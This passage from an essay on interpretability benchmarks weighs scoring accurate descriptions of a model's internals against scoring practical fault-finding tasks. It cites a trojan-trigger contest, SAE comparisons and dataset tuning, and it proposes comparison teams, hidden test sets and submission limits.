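The tracks above mostly reward accurate descriptions of a model. Commenters on Joseph's post disagreed about whether that is the right goal. One wanted mechanistic methods to be shown to work on a present-day problem, and doubted that extending them to images was "crucial" before they had been useful in any domain. This commenter still thought the research could be worth funding before then.

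Another commenter replied that the purpose of interpretability is to explain how models work, and that this would indirectly lead to better architectures and training. As an example, the commenter said interpretability research had explained in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The first commenter doubted this, and another participant was still confused about how in-context learning works.

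The best argument for practical tasks is that they allow comparison with methods that don't interpret anything. Chanin cites studies that found plain logistic regression beat classifiers built on SAE latents, and that prompting steered a language model better than SAEs did. A benchmark that scored only descriptions of a model's internals could not have produced either result, because logistic regression and prompting don't provide such descriptions.

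However, a method can do well on a practical task by using tricks that won't work elsewhere. The two methods that found all four secret triggers in the trojan contest could compare the faulty network with a clean one, which is rarely possible outside a contest. An engineer could also sort a Waterbirds classifier's mistakes by background and discover that it relies on the background. That solves the problem but wouldn't reveal a fault that no one thought to sort by, whereas an accurate description might. Mueller and colleagues likewise treat precisely locating a mechanism as a central goal in itself.

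I think a benchmark should score both and keep the scores separate. In a practical track, each team would use the method being tested to identify an unknown fault in a network within a fixed time. The organisers would check an answer by adding the suspected cause to new pictures and seeing whether the fault appears. A comparison team would get the same network and time but only ordinary tools, such as a list of the network's mistakes. A method's score would be how many more faults its users found than the comparison team.

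Once enough methods have results, the organisers could check whether methods with better description scores also find more faults. If they do, the description tests, which take fewer resources, could often replace the practical ones. If they don't, the description tests probably miss something that matters for finding faults. SAEBench gives some reason to expect this second outcome, because better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on its other metrics.

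Developers can tune a method to either kind of test. Arras and colleagues more than doubled the score of Integrated Gradients on CLEVR-XAI by choosing a starting colour that suited the dataset's grey backgrounds. Mueller and colleagues chose two of their four tasks because researchers had not yet studied them. In vision, the hidden set should contain new species, new kinds of fault and at least one network that entrants have never seen, because hidden photographs of the same species would offer little protection against tuning.

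The organisers should also limit how often each team can submit, because every official score reveals a little about the hidden set. They could replace part of that set each year and rerun the old entries on the new items. If one entry's score falls much further than the others', its developers probably tuned it to the old items.
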